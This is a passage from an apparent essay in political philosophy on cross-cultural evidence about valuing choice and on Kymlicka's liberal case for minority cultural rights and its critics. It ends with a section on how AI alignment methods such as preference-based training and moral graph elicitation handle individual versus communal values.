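The second study used a computer game for practising mathematics, in which ten- and eleven-year-olds could make trivial choices such as the icon for their game piece. Anglo American children gained more from making these choices than Asian American children did. They preferred harder problems, for example, and said they liked mathematics more. Asian American children were keenest when they thought their classmates had chosen the icon, but believing that pupils at another school had chosen it did not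 have this effect.

These results give little support to a government that wants to choose for its citizens. The Asian American children worked well when people they trusted chose for them, but they preferred choosing for themselves to having a stranger choose. An official who assigns jobs or houses is a stranger to most citizens, and so is much more like the experimenter than like a mother.

Bao and Lam (2008), in *Who Makes the Choice?*, tested the idea on Chinese children in Hong Kong. In one experiment, 58 pupils aged about ten looked for words hidden in a grid of Chinese characters. Those who chose their puzzle's theme found 16.11 words on average, compared with 13.52 for those who believed their mothers had chosen it. They also rated the puzzle higher, at 5.00 out of 6 compared with 4.32.

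Children who felt close to their mothers liked the puzzle about equally whoever had chosen it, while the others liked it much less when their mothers had chosen. But choosing the puzzle themselves helped children find more words, however close they were to their mothers. When Bao and Lam repeated the experiment with teachers in place of mothers, the averages were 16.71 and 12.83 words.

So these children resembled the Anglo Americans in San Francisco more than one might expect, and a mother's choice did not clearly beat a child's own in any condition. The evidence has two weaknesses. Bao and Lam assigned whole classes to each condition, so one class may have been better at such puzzles, although they adjusted for the children's grades in Chinese. They also told every child that earlier pupils had received the opposite treatment, to make the effect stronger. Children whose mothers had supposedly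 chosen for them therefore knew that others had been free to choose, and may have resented it.

### Autonomy without independence

Bao and Lam explain their results by separating autonomy from having a choice. They work within self-determination theory, which holds that everyone has a basic need for autonomy. Its supporters define autonomy as how far someone "fully accepts, endorses, or stands behind" what she does. A girl who goes to piano lessons because her mother signed her up can be autonomous if she agrees that the lessons are worthwhile, while a girl who picks the piano from a list of instruments she dislikes may not be. Independence, by contrast, means acting without relying on other people or following their wishes.

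Researchers often measure autonomy with a formula. Bao and Lam asked 99 pupils to rate twenty reasons for doing their schoolwork from 1 to 6, and then averaged the ratings within four groups of reasons:

- intrinsic (*I*), such as "because it is fun to learn"
- identified (*D*), such as thinking that it is important to study new things
- introjected (*J*), such as wanting classmates to think one is smart
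- external (*E*), such as the teacher's supervision

The standard index is 2*I* + *D* − *J* − 2*E*. A pupil with averages of 4 for *I*, 6 for *D*, 2 for *J* and 2 for *E* scores 8 + 6 − 2 − 4 = 8, on a scale from −15 to 15. Her score doesn't depend on whether she chose her school or any of her subjects. Bao and Lam found that pupils with higher scores were more motivated whether or not they felt close to their teachers.

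For *Differentiating Autonomy from Individualism and Independence* (2003), Valery Chirkov, Richard Ryan and two colleagues asked 559 people in South Korea, Turkey, Russia and the United States why they followed various customs, some individualist and others collectivist. In all four countries, people who endorsed their reasons for following a custom tended to report greater well-being, whether the custom was individualist or collectivist.

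This is good evidence that people outside the West also care about autonomy in this sense. But the result is partly built into the measure, since people who act out of guilt or fear score low and are also likely to feel bad. The index uses a weaker definition of autonomy than liberals do. It records only whether people accept their ends, whereas Kymlicka wants them to be able to examine those ends. Amal, who taught herself to be shy in Cairo, would score well on the index, but so would a population that had learned never to question its customs.

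A choice-based future guarantees people many lives to choose from, but not that they will accept the one they have. A man can have a hundred islands to choose from and still move to one out of guilt. The Hong Kong and four-country results support letting people refuse what others ask of them and having those others explain their requests. The results are much weaker evidence about how many islands people should have to choose from.

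### Feeling free and being happy

The World Values Survey asks people in dozens of countries to rate, from 1 to 10, how much free choice and control they have over how their lives turn out. Ronald Inglehart, Roberto Foa, Christopher Peterson and Christian Welzel used its data in *Development, Freedom, and Rising Happiness* (2008). They found that happiness rose between 1981 and 2007 in 45 of the 52 countries with enough data, and that it tended to rise most where people's sense of free choice had also grown. They concluded that economic growth, democracy and tolerance make people happier largely by giving them more freedom.

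Ronald Fischer and Diana Boer reached a similar result with other data in *What Is More Important for National Well-Being: Money or Autonomy?* (2011). They combined studies of anxiety, burnout and general psychological health covering about 420,000 people in 63 countries. People in more individualist countries had better psychological health on average, and individualism predicted this more consistently than national wealth did.

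Such correlations may arise because freedom makes people happy, because cheerful people feel freer, or because some people give high ratings to everything. Suppose people in two countries feel equally free and equally happy, and would rate both at 6 if they answered accurately. If politeness leads people in one country to add 2 to every answer, that country will appear both freer and happier. Inglehart and his colleagues partly avoided this problem by studying changes over time, because habits of answering probably change more slowly than happiness does. Fischer and Boer relied on questions about symptoms, but they compared countries, and individualist countries could be healthier even if the most individualist people within them are not healthier than their fellow citizens.

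People can also feel free in countries that restrict them. In the latest complete wave of the World Values Survey (2017–2022), Mexicans rated their freedom higher on average than Americans did, and Japanese respondents rated theirs much lower. When Gallup has asked people in recent years whether they are satisfied with their freedom to choose what to do with their lives, more than nine in ten have said yes in Vietnam, Cambodia and Uzbekistan, about as many as in Finland. Some may have been afraid to complain to an interviewer. Others may have meant that they were less poor and restricted than their parents had been, or that they wanted little that the government forbids.

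The Global Flourishing Study, whose main results appeared in 2025, further weakens the idea that happiness depends mostly on individualism. Its researchers are following more than 200,000 people in 22 countries and territories and asking about their happiness, health, relationships, meaning and character. In the first round, Indonesians reported the highest levels of flourishing and Japanese people the lowest, although researchers usually call both countries collectivist. Richer countries often did worse on meaning and relationships. Japanese respondents tend to avoid the ends of a scale, so the real gap may be smaller, but even a large correction for this would not make Indonesians appear unhappy.

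### Approving of choice

The Israeli psychologist Shalom Schwartz asked people to rank values as guides in their own lives. In *Value Hierarchies Across Cultures* (2001), he and Anat Bardi compared representative samples from 13 countries with samples of teachers from 56 countries and students from 54. Self-direction, which covers independent thought and choosing one's own goals, was consistently among the most important values, along with benevolence towards people one is close to and concern for everyone's welfare. Tradition and power ranked near the bottom.

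People nearly everywhere seem to care about directing their own lives, but they care at least as much about other people. This kind of ranking does not show what someone thinks she should do when she has to choose between taking a better job and helping her father.

The World Values Survey also asks which qualities children should learn at home. Chinese respondents have picked independence more often than Americans have and obedience much less often, contrary to what Lee Kuan Yew's claims about Asian values would suggest. But the answers are hard to interpret, because a parent in Shanghai may want her daughter to be independent enough to do her homework without help and still expect a say in whom she marries.

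Countries differ far more on questions about what other people may do. In *Freedom Rising* (2013), Welzel built an index of what he calls emancipative values from questions about children's independence, sexual equality, political voice, and whether divorce, abortion and homosexuality can be justified. Swedes scored far higher than Jordanians or Egyptians. Younger generations scored higher than older ones in most parts of the world, though regions started from very different levels.

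A defender of UniGov needs support for this second kind of freedom, the freedom of other people. A man can rate his control over his own life at ten out of ten and still think his daughter should have none over hers. Many Egyptian Muslims told Pew that apostates should die. That question was about other people's freedom, and these respondents may have valued their own highly.

### Whom the researchers asked

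Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan argued in *The Weirdest People in the World?* (2010) that psychologists had drawn conclusions about all of humanity from a small part of it. They cited a count showing that 96% of participants in studies from leading journals came from Western industrialised countries, which had about 12% of the world's population. They called such societies WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). People from these societies are also unusual in their results on many tests. For example, most Americans see two equal lines as different lengths if one has arrowheads pointing inwards and the other has arrowheads pointing outwards, but San foragers in the Kalahari hardly notice the illusion.

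Their warning applies to research on choice, since much of the early work on its benefits used American students. It applies nearly as much to the studies that found cultural differences. Savani and his colleagues compared Americans with middle-class Indians, and many of the Singaporeans in later experiments were students. Results from Singaporean students may not hold for Asians in other occupations or countries, such as fishermen in Sumatra.

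*Does Choice Mean Freedom and Well-Being?* (Markus and Schwartz 2010) describes differences in attitudes to choice within the United States. The psychologist Nicole Stephens and her colleagues asked firefighters and business students how they would feel if a friend bought the same car as theirs. The business students were more likely to be annoyed, because the car no longer set them apart, while the firefighters tended to be pleased. If working-class Americans care less about making distinctive choices, "American" is too broad a label for the value that university graduates place on them.

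"Eastern" is also too broad a category. For *Beyond the 'East–West' Dichotomy* (2016), Vivian Vignoles and colleagues surveyed more than 7,000 adults from 55 cultural groups in 33 countries. They replaced the single contrast between independent and interdependent people with seven dimensions, including whether people direct themselves or are open to others' influence when making decisions, whether they rely on themselves or on others, and whether they say what they think or maintain harmony. No part of the world was consistently independent or interdependent. A person can insist on making her own decisions and also expect her brothers to lend her money, so we can infer little from her coming from a "collectivist" country about how she would use a right to leave it.

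In Many Labs 2, Klein and colleagues tested 28 findings and concluded that the location of an experiment usually made little difference to whether a finding held up. Muthukrishna, Schimmelpfennig and Spicer dispute that conclusion in *Re-analyzing ML2*. Measuring culture in other ways makes the differences slightly larger but doesn't change the overall result. Most of the findings had nothing to do with choice, so the project is better evidence about psychology in general than about whether Indians value choosing.

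Even with a perfect sample, the survey questions would still cause problems. People usually rate their own independence by comparing themselves with their neighbours, so a fairly independent woman in a very independent town may call herself average. Tripathi (2018) notes that people also report their own motives unreliably and that few tasks mean the same thing in different cultures. Tripathi therefore measured how much voluntary online work Americans and Indians did after receiving cues that they were free to decide. Pollsters cannot easily observe behaviour in this way when they want to know whether people would accept a political order.

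### What a life of choosing does to people

If making choices changes people, a future based on individual choice will partly shape people to suit it. Nanakdewa and colleagues (2021) studied this in *The salience of choice fuels independence*, with 1,288 participants in the United States, Singapore and India. Some people recalled choices they had made, while others recalled things they had done. Singaporean students who recalled choices then represented themselves as larger than their peers, and were quicker to recognise words connected with independence. Americans who recalled choices rated themselves as physically stronger.

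In further studies, participants from all three countries imagined working for an organisation that emphasised choice. They expected to express their opinions more there and preferred it as a workplace. The paper suggests that exposure to choice may be making the world more individualist.

The idea is plausible, but drawing oneself slightly larger is very different from leaving one's village. Psychologists have often failed to replicate experiments in which a brief reminder changes how people think, and these experiments do not show how long any effect lasts. Finding an imaginary employer appealing also doesn't require people to give anything up.

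There is some evidence that thinking about choice makes Americans harsher. Savani's dissertation reports that Americans who had been thinking of another person's actions as choices were more likely to blame people for their misfortunes and more opposed to policies that helped society by limiting individual liberty. In an experiment described by PsyPost, American and Indian students chose among items such as pens and chocolate bars, then saw a photograph of a poor child and read about his life. Choosing reduced the Americans' empathy but had no effect on the Indians'. If this difference is real, the effect comes from what Americans have learned to associate with choice, and people brought up with other associations might not show it.

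These experiments bear on neutrality of effect, which concerns whether a framework favors some ways of life over others. If living under a framework repeatedly reminds people that they could live elsewhere, it may make them more independent-minded. That would favor communities built around individual choice over communities such as monasteries. The evidence is too thin to show how large this effect would be. Even a large effect would not contradict Patten, who never promised that every way of life would do equally well. His claim is that the reasons for the framework are neutral, and no experiment can test that.

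### From what people value to what is valuable

Even if researchers solved all these problems and found that only North Americans and northern Europeans cared much about individual choice, that would not show that choice matters less than those people think. In 1700 very few people anywhere wanted to abolish slavery, and those few were right. A finding that everyone valued choice would not show that it matters, either, since almost every society on record has treated women as subordinate to men, often with the approval of many women.

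Agreement between cultures can still be evidence, because a common bias is a less likely explanation when people with very different histories reach the same judgment separately than when people in one village agree. But the judgments must be separate. If Nanakdewa and colleagues are right that practice in choosing makes people favour it, more people will approve of choice as shopping, schooling and smartphones spread, whether or not it deserves their approval. A poll taken on Alexander's islands after two generations would have the same flaw as a convert's contentment, because the islanders would be judging the system by standards they had learned from living under it.

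The data are a bigger problem for the claim that everybody would in fact choose a choice-based order. Nobody has asked a representative sample of the world's population whether they would. Pollsters have asked whether people feel free and what children should learn, but not whether people would let their own children board UniGov's boat, or give up their right to leave if their neighbours had to give it up too. The answers so far suggest that most people would want a good deal of freedom for themselves, and that in many countries large numbers would deny some of it to others. Even if nine in ten of the world's eight billion people accepted the order, 800 million would not.

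No rival order would have everyone's support either, and some defenders of choice do not rely on popular support. Rawls can reply that a father who would lock up his daughter knows he is not the daughter, which he would not know behind the veil of ignorance. A survey cannot refute that argument, because the people who answer it know their own place in society. For the same reason, a defender of Rawls cannot cite high ratings for personal freedom in Mexico or Vietnam as proof that people there agree with him.

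## Culture as a condition of choice: the liberal reply and its critics

People rarely invent the lives they choose between. A girl can hope to become a surgeon or a nun only where people already practise surgery or live in convents, and she learns from those around her what makes either life attractive. Communitarians cite such facts against liberalism. The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka accepts them but thinks they give liberals a reason to protect cultures, because people need a culture in order to choose.

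### A shipwreck with two languages

Kymlicka made this argument in *Liberalism, Community, and Culture* (1989), the book in which he also answered Sandel, and revised it in *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995). It has five steps:

1. Freedom includes choosing how to live and being able to change one's mind later.
2. To choose in this way, people need options that mean something to them.
3. They get these options from a societal culture, which offers meaningful ways of life in school, work, politics, worship and leisure.
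4. Access to one's own societal culture is therefore a matter of justice, as access to an income is.
5. Members of a minority can lose this access through decisions the majority makes, so they may need rights that the majority does not.

In *Politics in the Vernacular* (2001), Kymlicka defines a societal culture as one with its own territory and a language used in schools, courts, the media and government. Quebec has a societal culture in this sense, unlike a monastery. Members don't need to share a religion or customs. English-speaking Americans belong to the same societal culture, although they include Muslims, atheists, farmers and socialists.

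In the 1989 book, Kymlicka supports the claim about minority rights with a story adapted from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. In Dworkin's version, survivors of a shipwreck divide an island's resources fairly by giving everyone the same number of clamshells to bid with at an auction. Kymlicka adds a second, smaller ship whose passengers have a different culture.

Suppose 900 people arrive on the large ship and 100 on the small one, and each has 100 shells. The smaller group needs neighbouring plots to run a school and a court in its own language, and has to bid an extra 3,000 shells to get them. Each of its members then has 70 shells left for everything else. The larger group pays nothing extra, since its members will be the majority almost wherever they settle. If all 1,000 survivors shared the expense equally, each would have 97 shells left.

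Kymlicka thinks they should share it because nobody chooses their mother tongue. The British philosopher Brian Barry disagreed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiculturalism* (2010) reports his argument that people still have an opportunity even if their culture or religion makes them unwilling to take it. One of its examples is Simcha Goldman, a rabbi and US Air Force officer whose superiors would not let him wear a yarmulke in uniform. Barry could say that Goldman was free to take off the yarmulke. David Miller answers that people do not really have an opportunity if using it requires too great a sacrifice, and Goldman would have had to stop doing what he believed he owed to God.

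Barry's objection is weaker for language than for religion. A woman who speaks only French cannot follow a trial in English, however willing she is. A state can do without an official church, but it has to run its courts and schools in some language. Kymlicka notes that American officials drew state boundaries, and timed the admission of new states, so that English speakers would be a majority in each. UniGov would also need a language for its courts and embassies. It could pick the most common language for convenience, without claiming that language was better than the others. The choice would be neutral in its justification, but islanders who grew up speaking that language would have an advantage whenever they dealt with an official.

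Kymlicka argues that members of a minority have a claim to their own culture even if they could join the majority's, which has plenty of options. He grants that people can switch cultures and that some do so gladly, but he compares it to taking a vow of poverty. Some people choose to live with almost nothing, but nobody concludes that the rest have no claim to an income.

He gives immigrants a weaker claim than peoples whom a larger state absorbed against their will. Immigrants can ask for fairer terms, such as exemptions from dress codes, but he expects them to learn the majority's language because they chose to move. The distinction is hard to apply to refugees, or to a child who arrived at age three. It would also have an odd result on Alexander's islands. The first settlers could hardly ask others to help pay for their language, since they all chose to come, but their children could ask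 for that help.

### Quebec's language laws

Kymlicka distinguishes two kinds of protection that a group may want. External protections shield it from the economic and political power of the larger society, while internal restrictions limit its own members' liberty, usually to stop them from abandoning its customs. He thinks liberals can support external protections if the group does not use them to dominate others, but should reject restrictions on members' basic civil and political rights.

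Quebec is a good test. Most of its people speak French, but French speakers make up only about 2% of the population of Canada and the United States combined. In 1977 the province passed a law requiring commercial signs to be in French only and sending most children to French-language schools. The Supreme Court of Canada struck down the sign rule in 1988. Quebec kept a version of it for outdoor signs by invoking the "notwithstanding clause", which lets a legislature override certain constitutional rights for five years at a time. Since 1993 shops have been allowed to use other languages on signs as long as French is clearly predominant.

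The rule on signs is mostly an external protection, although it also binds French-speaking shopkeepers. The rule on schools is harder to classify. It prevents most French-speaking parents from sending their children to a publicly funded English school, and in 2005 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge from parents who wanted to do so. Kymlicka can say that a free education in English is not a basic liberty. But the rule exists partly because many French speakers might choose English if they could, as members of the small-language community did when each considered only her own advantage. A single rule can therefore protect a group from outsiders by restricting its own members.

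Charles Taylor defends Quebec on different grounds in *The Politics of Recognition* (1992), an essay Coulthard later answered. He argues that denying people recognition harms them because they form their identities in conversation with others. He also distinguishes two kinds of liberalism. In the first, the state applies the same rules to everyone and pursues no collective goals. In the second, which he prefers, the state may pursue a goal such as the survival of French, provided it respects people who don't share the goal and never restricts fundamental liberties, which for him include freedom of religion but not the choice of language on a shop sign.

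Taylor admits that liberalism is not neutral between cultures. It grew partly out of Christianity, and its separation of religion from politics is foreign to many Muslims. He thinks liberals should concede this and still refuse to compromise on some things, for instance by opposing those who wanted to kill the novelist Salman Rushdie for writing *The Satanic Verses*. He asks people to presume, when they begin studying another culture, that it has something of value to offer. But he does not think anyone can demand a favourable judgement in advance, since praise from people who have not studied a culture would be condescending.

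The two philosophers' reasons for protecting French lead to different policies. Kymlicka wants French speakers to be able to keep their language for as long as they wish. Taylor, who regards a language as an irreducibly social good, wants there to be French speakers in the future, and says that Quebec's policies "actively seek to create members of the community". Taylor's view probably fits better with what people who love a language want. *Cultural Success* points out that someone attached to a culture also wants it to flourish, and asks whether cultural rights include a right to that success.

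A right to success would be worrying, because a government could secure it only by limiting what the next generation may do. But Quebec's ordinary schools do much the same as Ontario's. Ontario's schools turn immigrants' children into English speakers, and hardly anybody calls this a collective goal, because English would be safe without a law.

Quebec has restricted more than language. Policy Options criticises two later laws that also invoke the notwithstanding clause, one tightening the rules on English and the other banning religious symbols. The second, passed in 2019, keeps new teachers from wearing a headscarf at work. Taylor publicly opposed it, and it is hard to defend on his terms because he counts religious freedom among the liberties that a collective goal may not override.

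### Whether people need one whole culture

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron thinks people need cultural materials but not membership in one particular culture. In *Minority Cultures and the Cosmopolitan Alternative* (1992), he takes his picture of the modern self from Rushdie, who had described his novel as a celebration of mixture. Waldron imagines someone in San Francisco who has Irish ancestors, eats Chinese food and listens to Italian opera. This person may have learned about courage from the Bible, Roman myths and the Grimms' fairy tales, which come from different cultures. Waldron also warns that loyalty to a community often includes "ancient hatreds of one's neighbors".

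Kymlicka replies that people borrow stories from everywhere, but make sense of them through the language and practices around them. American children read the Grimms in English, for example. This is a good reply, but it supports running schools and courts in a minority's language much better than it supports preserving the minority's customs. *Liberal Multiculturalism Reconsidered* adds that people can fully evaluate their own values only by comparing them with those of other cultures. If so, protecting a culture by keeping its members away from outsiders would defeat Kymlicka's purpose.

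Waldron goes too far when he says that immersing oneself in the traditions of an aboriginal culture means an "artificial dislocation" from what is going on in the world. The Māori speakers who made recordings for Te Hiku Media were helping to build software to preserve their language.

In *National Self-Determination* (1990), Avishai Margalit and Joseph Raz give a reason to care about group membership itself. They describe "encompassing groups", whose culture shapes many parts of their members' lives, from food and holidays to work and marriage. People belong to such a group without having to achieve anything, so a Catalan surgeon who has to give up surgery after repeated mistakes is still Catalan. Personhood, as Menkiti describes it, lacks this security because people must earn it and can fail. Because members identify with the group, they may lose some of their self-respect when others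 despise it.

This explains better than a list of options why someone might want her own culture and not an equally rich substitute. But how much self-respect depends on one's group is a question for psychologists, and it surely varies from person to person. Waldron's San Franciscan may not care what people think of the Irish, and others suffer contempt mainly from members of their own group.

### What group rights do to women

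In her essay *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, first published in 1997, the political philosopher Susan Moller Okin describes "a real tension" between promoting women's equality and preserving endangered cultures. She argues that customs about marriage, divorce and children are central to most cultures, and that they govern women's lives far more than men's. A group that gains control over family law therefore gains control mostly over women.

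One of her examples is France, which in the 1980s quietly accommodated immigrant cultures by letting men bring several wives into the country, without asking the women what they thought. When reporters finally asked the wives, many said that polygamy had been barely tolerable in Africa and was unbearable in a small French apartment.

A rule of the Santa Clara Pueblo in New Mexico shows why Kymlicka's two categories may not settle such cases. The Pueblo granted membership to the children of men who married outsiders, but not to the children of women who did. Julia Martinez, whose husband was Navajo, sued on behalf of her daughter. In 1978 the US Supreme Court held that federal courts could not hear her claim against the Pueblo, so the self-government that protected the Pueblo from outside interference also prevented her from challenging the rule in those courts.

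Kymlicka agrees with Okin that liberals should oppose such restrictions, and notes that feminists and multiculturalists both deny that equality always means identical treatment. But liberals can oppose a rule without wanting the state to overrule it. The political theorist Jeff Spinner-Halev argues that a state that has oppressed a people is badly placed to impose reforms on them, except to prevent serious physical harm. That is a strong reason for caution, though women like Martinez would have to wait for a change that she had already sought from the Pueblo without success.

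Okin also suggested that women in a strongly patriarchal minority might be better off if their culture died out or, preferably, changed. Critics accused her of treating these women as victims who could not judge for themselves, an assumption that the women Mahmood met in Cairo show can be wrong. Okin's practical proposal avoids this mistake, because she wanted governments to hear from women before granting their group any rights. She especially wanted them to hear from younger women, since older women often have a stake in enforcing the group's customs.

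In a later essay, *"Mistresses of Their Own Destiny"* (2002), Okin argued that girls are often the least able to leave a group, because they tend to get less schooling and marry earlier. UniGov's class would reach them only if their parents let them attend as often as their brothers. A girl may also love her family and want to stay, and she would then need a better position at home more than a ticket to leave.

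### Culture as an inheritance

Bhikhu Parekh, an Indian-born British political theorist, objects in *Rethinking Multiculturalism* (2000) that Kymlicka values a culture only as a source of options for people who want to run their own lives. Many people see their culture as an inheritance from their ancestors or a trust from God, which they should look after and pass on. Parekh thinks Kymlicka expects everyone to relate to their culture as liberals do.

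Kymlicka could answer that a government and a group's members may have different reasons for keeping the same thing. A city may exempt a church from tax because it feeds the poor, while the congregation goes there to worship. This answer works only as long as both reasons support keeping it. If the children of a small people would have more options in the majority's culture and could join it easily, Kymlicka's reason for protecting their own culture becomes weaker, though a member who promised her grandmother to keep its songs alive has as much reason to do so as before.

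Parekh doesn't think liberals, or anyone else, can supply an impartial framework for different cultures. He proposes starting from a society's "operative public values", the ones its people already live by in their constitution, laws and everyday dealings. When a minority's practice offends these values, the majority should ask the minority to explain the practice before deciding whether to allow it. The minority may appeal to its own traditions, then show how the practice supports the rest of its way of life, and finally offer reasons that outsiders could accept. The majority has to defend its values too, and may end up changing them.

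Parekh applies this procedure to polygamy. Critics usually say that a man with several wives treats women as inferior. A defender can answer that the law could let women have several husbands as well, so the majority needs better reasons for insisting on monogamy. Parekh thinks it has them and concludes that a liberal society may refuse to recognise polygamy. The discussion still helps the majority find out why it believes in monogamy.

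Discussion will not settle every dispute, and Parekh says that if a decision is urgent, the society's operative public values should prevail. The majority thus supplies both the starting point of the discussion and the result when it fails. Kelly (2001), in *Justice and Communitarian Identity Politics*, raises a similar problem for Michael Walzer, who thinks a society's shared values determine what justice requires there. She asks why people with unpopular views should "accept that the dominant morality binds them". In ancient Athens, for instance, the shared idea of citizenship excluded resident foreigners, so Walzer finds no clear ground for saying that they should have been made citizens.

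Parekh is in a better position than Walzer because he also accepts a few universal values, such as human dignity, which a minority can appeal to against the majority. Liberals also worry that rights become open to bargaining. A woman's right to refuse a husband, for example, should not depend on how well her uncles argue, and they are more likely than she is to be invited to speak.

Taylor later proposed a similar conversation between civilisations about human rights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, participants would agree on norms while still disagreeing about the reasons for them. But people who agree on a general norm may still disagree about what it forbids. A Muslim who supports amputation for theft and a liberal who is horrified by it can both accept a ban on cruel punishment.

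### What liberals can claim, and what their critics can

Joseph Raz, who wrote with Margalit on self-determination, defends autonomy in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) as part of a good life, at least in modern societies. He does not claim that the state should be neutral about the good. He says autonomy requires certain mental abilities, independence from coercion and manipulation, and an adequate range of options. To illustrate the need for adequate options, he imagines a woman on a small island with a fierce animal that hunts her. She makes choices all day, but they are all about staying alive, so she is not in charge of her life.

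Raz adds that autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue something worthwhile. He therefore thinks a government should help keep good options available, perhaps by supporting an opera house, and may discourage worthless ones. It should not usually force people to give up a worthless but harmless pastime, because coercion damages autonomy. Like Taylor, he thinks many options, such as monogamous marriage, depend on a shared understanding.

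Designers of a choice-based future could claim that its justification is neutral between conceptions of the good, admit that it relies on a thin conception of the good, or openly defend autonomy, as Raz does. Their choice would affect how UniGov treats a sect in which parents hide every other way of life from their children.

Designers who claim only neutrality of justification can say that UniGov protects exit because people disagree and would otherwise fight. They can require the sect to tell its children that leaving is legal, but they will struggle to justify teaching the children much about where they might go. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), Chandran Kukathas bases liberalism on freedom of conscience and association rather than autonomy, and would tolerate even communities that "bring up children unschooled and illiterate". His archipelago comes closer to neutrality than Alexander's,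 but many people raised in such communities could make little use of their right to leave.

Designers who adopt a thin conception of the good can say that every child benefits from a language, an education and some knowledge of other lives. Kymlicka's argument is of this kind, and it justifies the compulsory class and perhaps help for islands whose languages are disappearing. But designers then have to tell the sect's parents that they are wrong about part of what is good for their children. This seems the most honest defence of Archipelago, since Alexander's class already assumes a thin conception of the good.

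An open defence of autonomy gives UniGov stronger reasons to intervene. Raz urges caution, but he thinks a liberal state may gradually assimilate a community that fails to prepare its children for an autonomous life, even if its culture dies as a result. Officials would also have to decide which options were worth supporting, which is awkward for designers who turned to consent because earlier utopians had been too sure of what was good.

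Critics of liberalism cannot claim neutrality either. Taylor's Quebec promotes the survival of French, which an English-speaking shopkeeper in Montreal may not regard as a good. Parekh's dialogue suits people who are willing to give outsiders reasons for what they do. Nama wears the veil because God commands it, and she might have little to add to that reason. The Mohawk lacrosse players might decline to join a conversation that Canada had convened.

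Most of these critics never promised to be neutral, so they break no promise by favoring one conception of the good. But they owe the shopkeeper a reason to accept that conception, just as liberals owe one to the sect. Even if the reason doesn't convince her, Taylor's liberalism guarantees her fundamental liberties, and she can move to Ontario, as many English-speaking Quebecers did after 1977.

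## Individual preferences and relational values in AI alignment

Alignment means getting AI systems to act on human intentions or values, and developers usually begin with the preferences of individuals. When they decide whose judgments a system will learn from, they make a choice similar to that of Quebec's politicians, who have to defend in public the conception of the good that their schools promote.

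The standard method of aligning AI systems with human preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A rater reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers use many such picks to train a second model to score answers. Typically, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is modelled as 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*a* − *b*)), where *a* and *b* are the two scores. Developers then train the AI system to produce answers that score highly. If 70 of 100 raters prefer A, its score will be higher by ln(70/30), or about 0.85, and the system will learn to favour answers like it. The comparisons don't record why the raters chose as they did, or whether the 30 who disagreed belong to the same tradition. Neuman (2026) points out in *Justice After Identity* that designing this process is political philosophy as well as engineering, since someone has to decide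 whose judgments count.

### Values with reasons attached

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) objects that preferences leave out too much. A woman who puts her career ahead of her relationships makes the same choices whether she is ambitious or giving in to social pressure, so her choices alone don't show her reasons. A ranking of outcomes also cannot capture the fact that audiences applaud to show appreciation. This second objection is close to Taylor's point about the toast.

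Some developers also write principles for a system to follow, such as "be helpful". Edelman and colleagues think such principles are too vague. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, "be helpful" does not settle whether to give the answers, refuse or explain the material.

They propose "thick models of value", which restrict what can count as a value and record how values are connected. A grammar restricts what counts as a sentence in the same way, without determining what anyone says. One model might accept only things a person considers part of living well, which excludes mere means such as wealth. Another might require a norm to come from a practice that a community accepts. Unlike a ranking, a model can also record that someone values honesty because it makes trust possible.

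The most developed example is Moral Graph Elicitation, which Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues based partly on Taylor's account of agency. Taylor held that people do more than weigh their desires by strength, because they also judge some desires to be worthier than others. The method works roughly as follows:

1. A language model interviews a participant about a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion.
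2. It asks what the participant would pay attention to when choosing an answer. Someone who began with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" might settle on whether the girl can talk to mentors she trusts.
3. Participants compare these criteria in pairs and judge whether someone who moved from one to the other would become wiser in that situation.
4. An algorithm combines the judgments into a graph and finds the criteria that the group considers wisest.

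In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win. That is a high level of agreement for such a divisive subject, but people in other countries, such as Egypt or South Korea, might judge the process differently.

The method still starts from individuals. It could record that a woman wants to save her island's language because the islanders share it, but only as her own criterion, alongside other people's. Edelman and colleagues also want the interview to get past slogans, which may change what a religious participant means. A scriptural command is not always a slogan, and an interviewer who kept asking Nama what lay behind God's command to wear the veil might end up with a consideration she finds less important.

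Edelman and colleagues mention another technique that starts from groups, in which software infers a norm from collective behaviour that individual desires do not explain. Its weakness is that people may follow a norm only because they are afraid to break it. They acknowledge that thick models are "still mostly theoretical". Their larger plans also remain proposals, including AI intermediaries that would bargain for thousands of consumers and pay companies according to how much they improved those consumers' lives.

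### Flourishing and communities

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue that AI should help people flourish as well as avoid harming them. The group includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They write that the user is "not an atomized unit of preference", because relationships form her identity and her flourishing is hard to separate from her family's. They cite the Confucian emphasis on harmony, obligation and self-cultivation, alongside Aristotle, Buddhism and existentialism.

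Confucian thought has only a limited influence on Laukkonen and colleagues' proposal. Rosemont and Ames would say that the user is her relationships, whereas Laukkonen and colleagues let users and communities decide what a system should pursue. They hope that developers will release adaptable models, that communities will adjust them to their own values, and that many institutions will share oversight. This resembles Archipelago, with a different assistant for each community. They contrast their approach with China's requirement that AI systems follow "core socialist values".

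Their paper is a research agenda, but researchers have tested parts of it. For example, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had about a thousand demographically representative participants draft principles for a language model. The resulting model showed less social bias and did equally well on standard tests. Like the raters, however, the participants contributed as individuals.

In *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) give communities a more definite role in their account of trust. They draw on ubuntu and treat trust as a long relationship between developers and the people their systems affect, and they hold that no certificate can replace that relationship. They also prefer "respect for persons" to the usual medical principle of respect for autonomy because it accounts for both communal ties and individual choices.

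One of their examples is a system that helps doctors prescribe antibiotics. Patients, clinicians, pharmacists and developers would define its purpose together. The community would vet it and help decide which data it uses. The participants would also agree on what counts as success, perhaps fewer unnecessary prescriptions without longer delays in treatment. Each patient could still control how others reuse her data and refuse without penalty.

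Antibiotics suit this approach well, because each unnecessary prescription may slightly help one anxious patient while adding to resistance that harms everyone. A system trained only on patients' satisfaction would probably prescribe too many. But the example is hypothetical. And although the individual controls protect a patient who refuses the system when her community accepts it, they do not help one who wants it when her community has turned it down.

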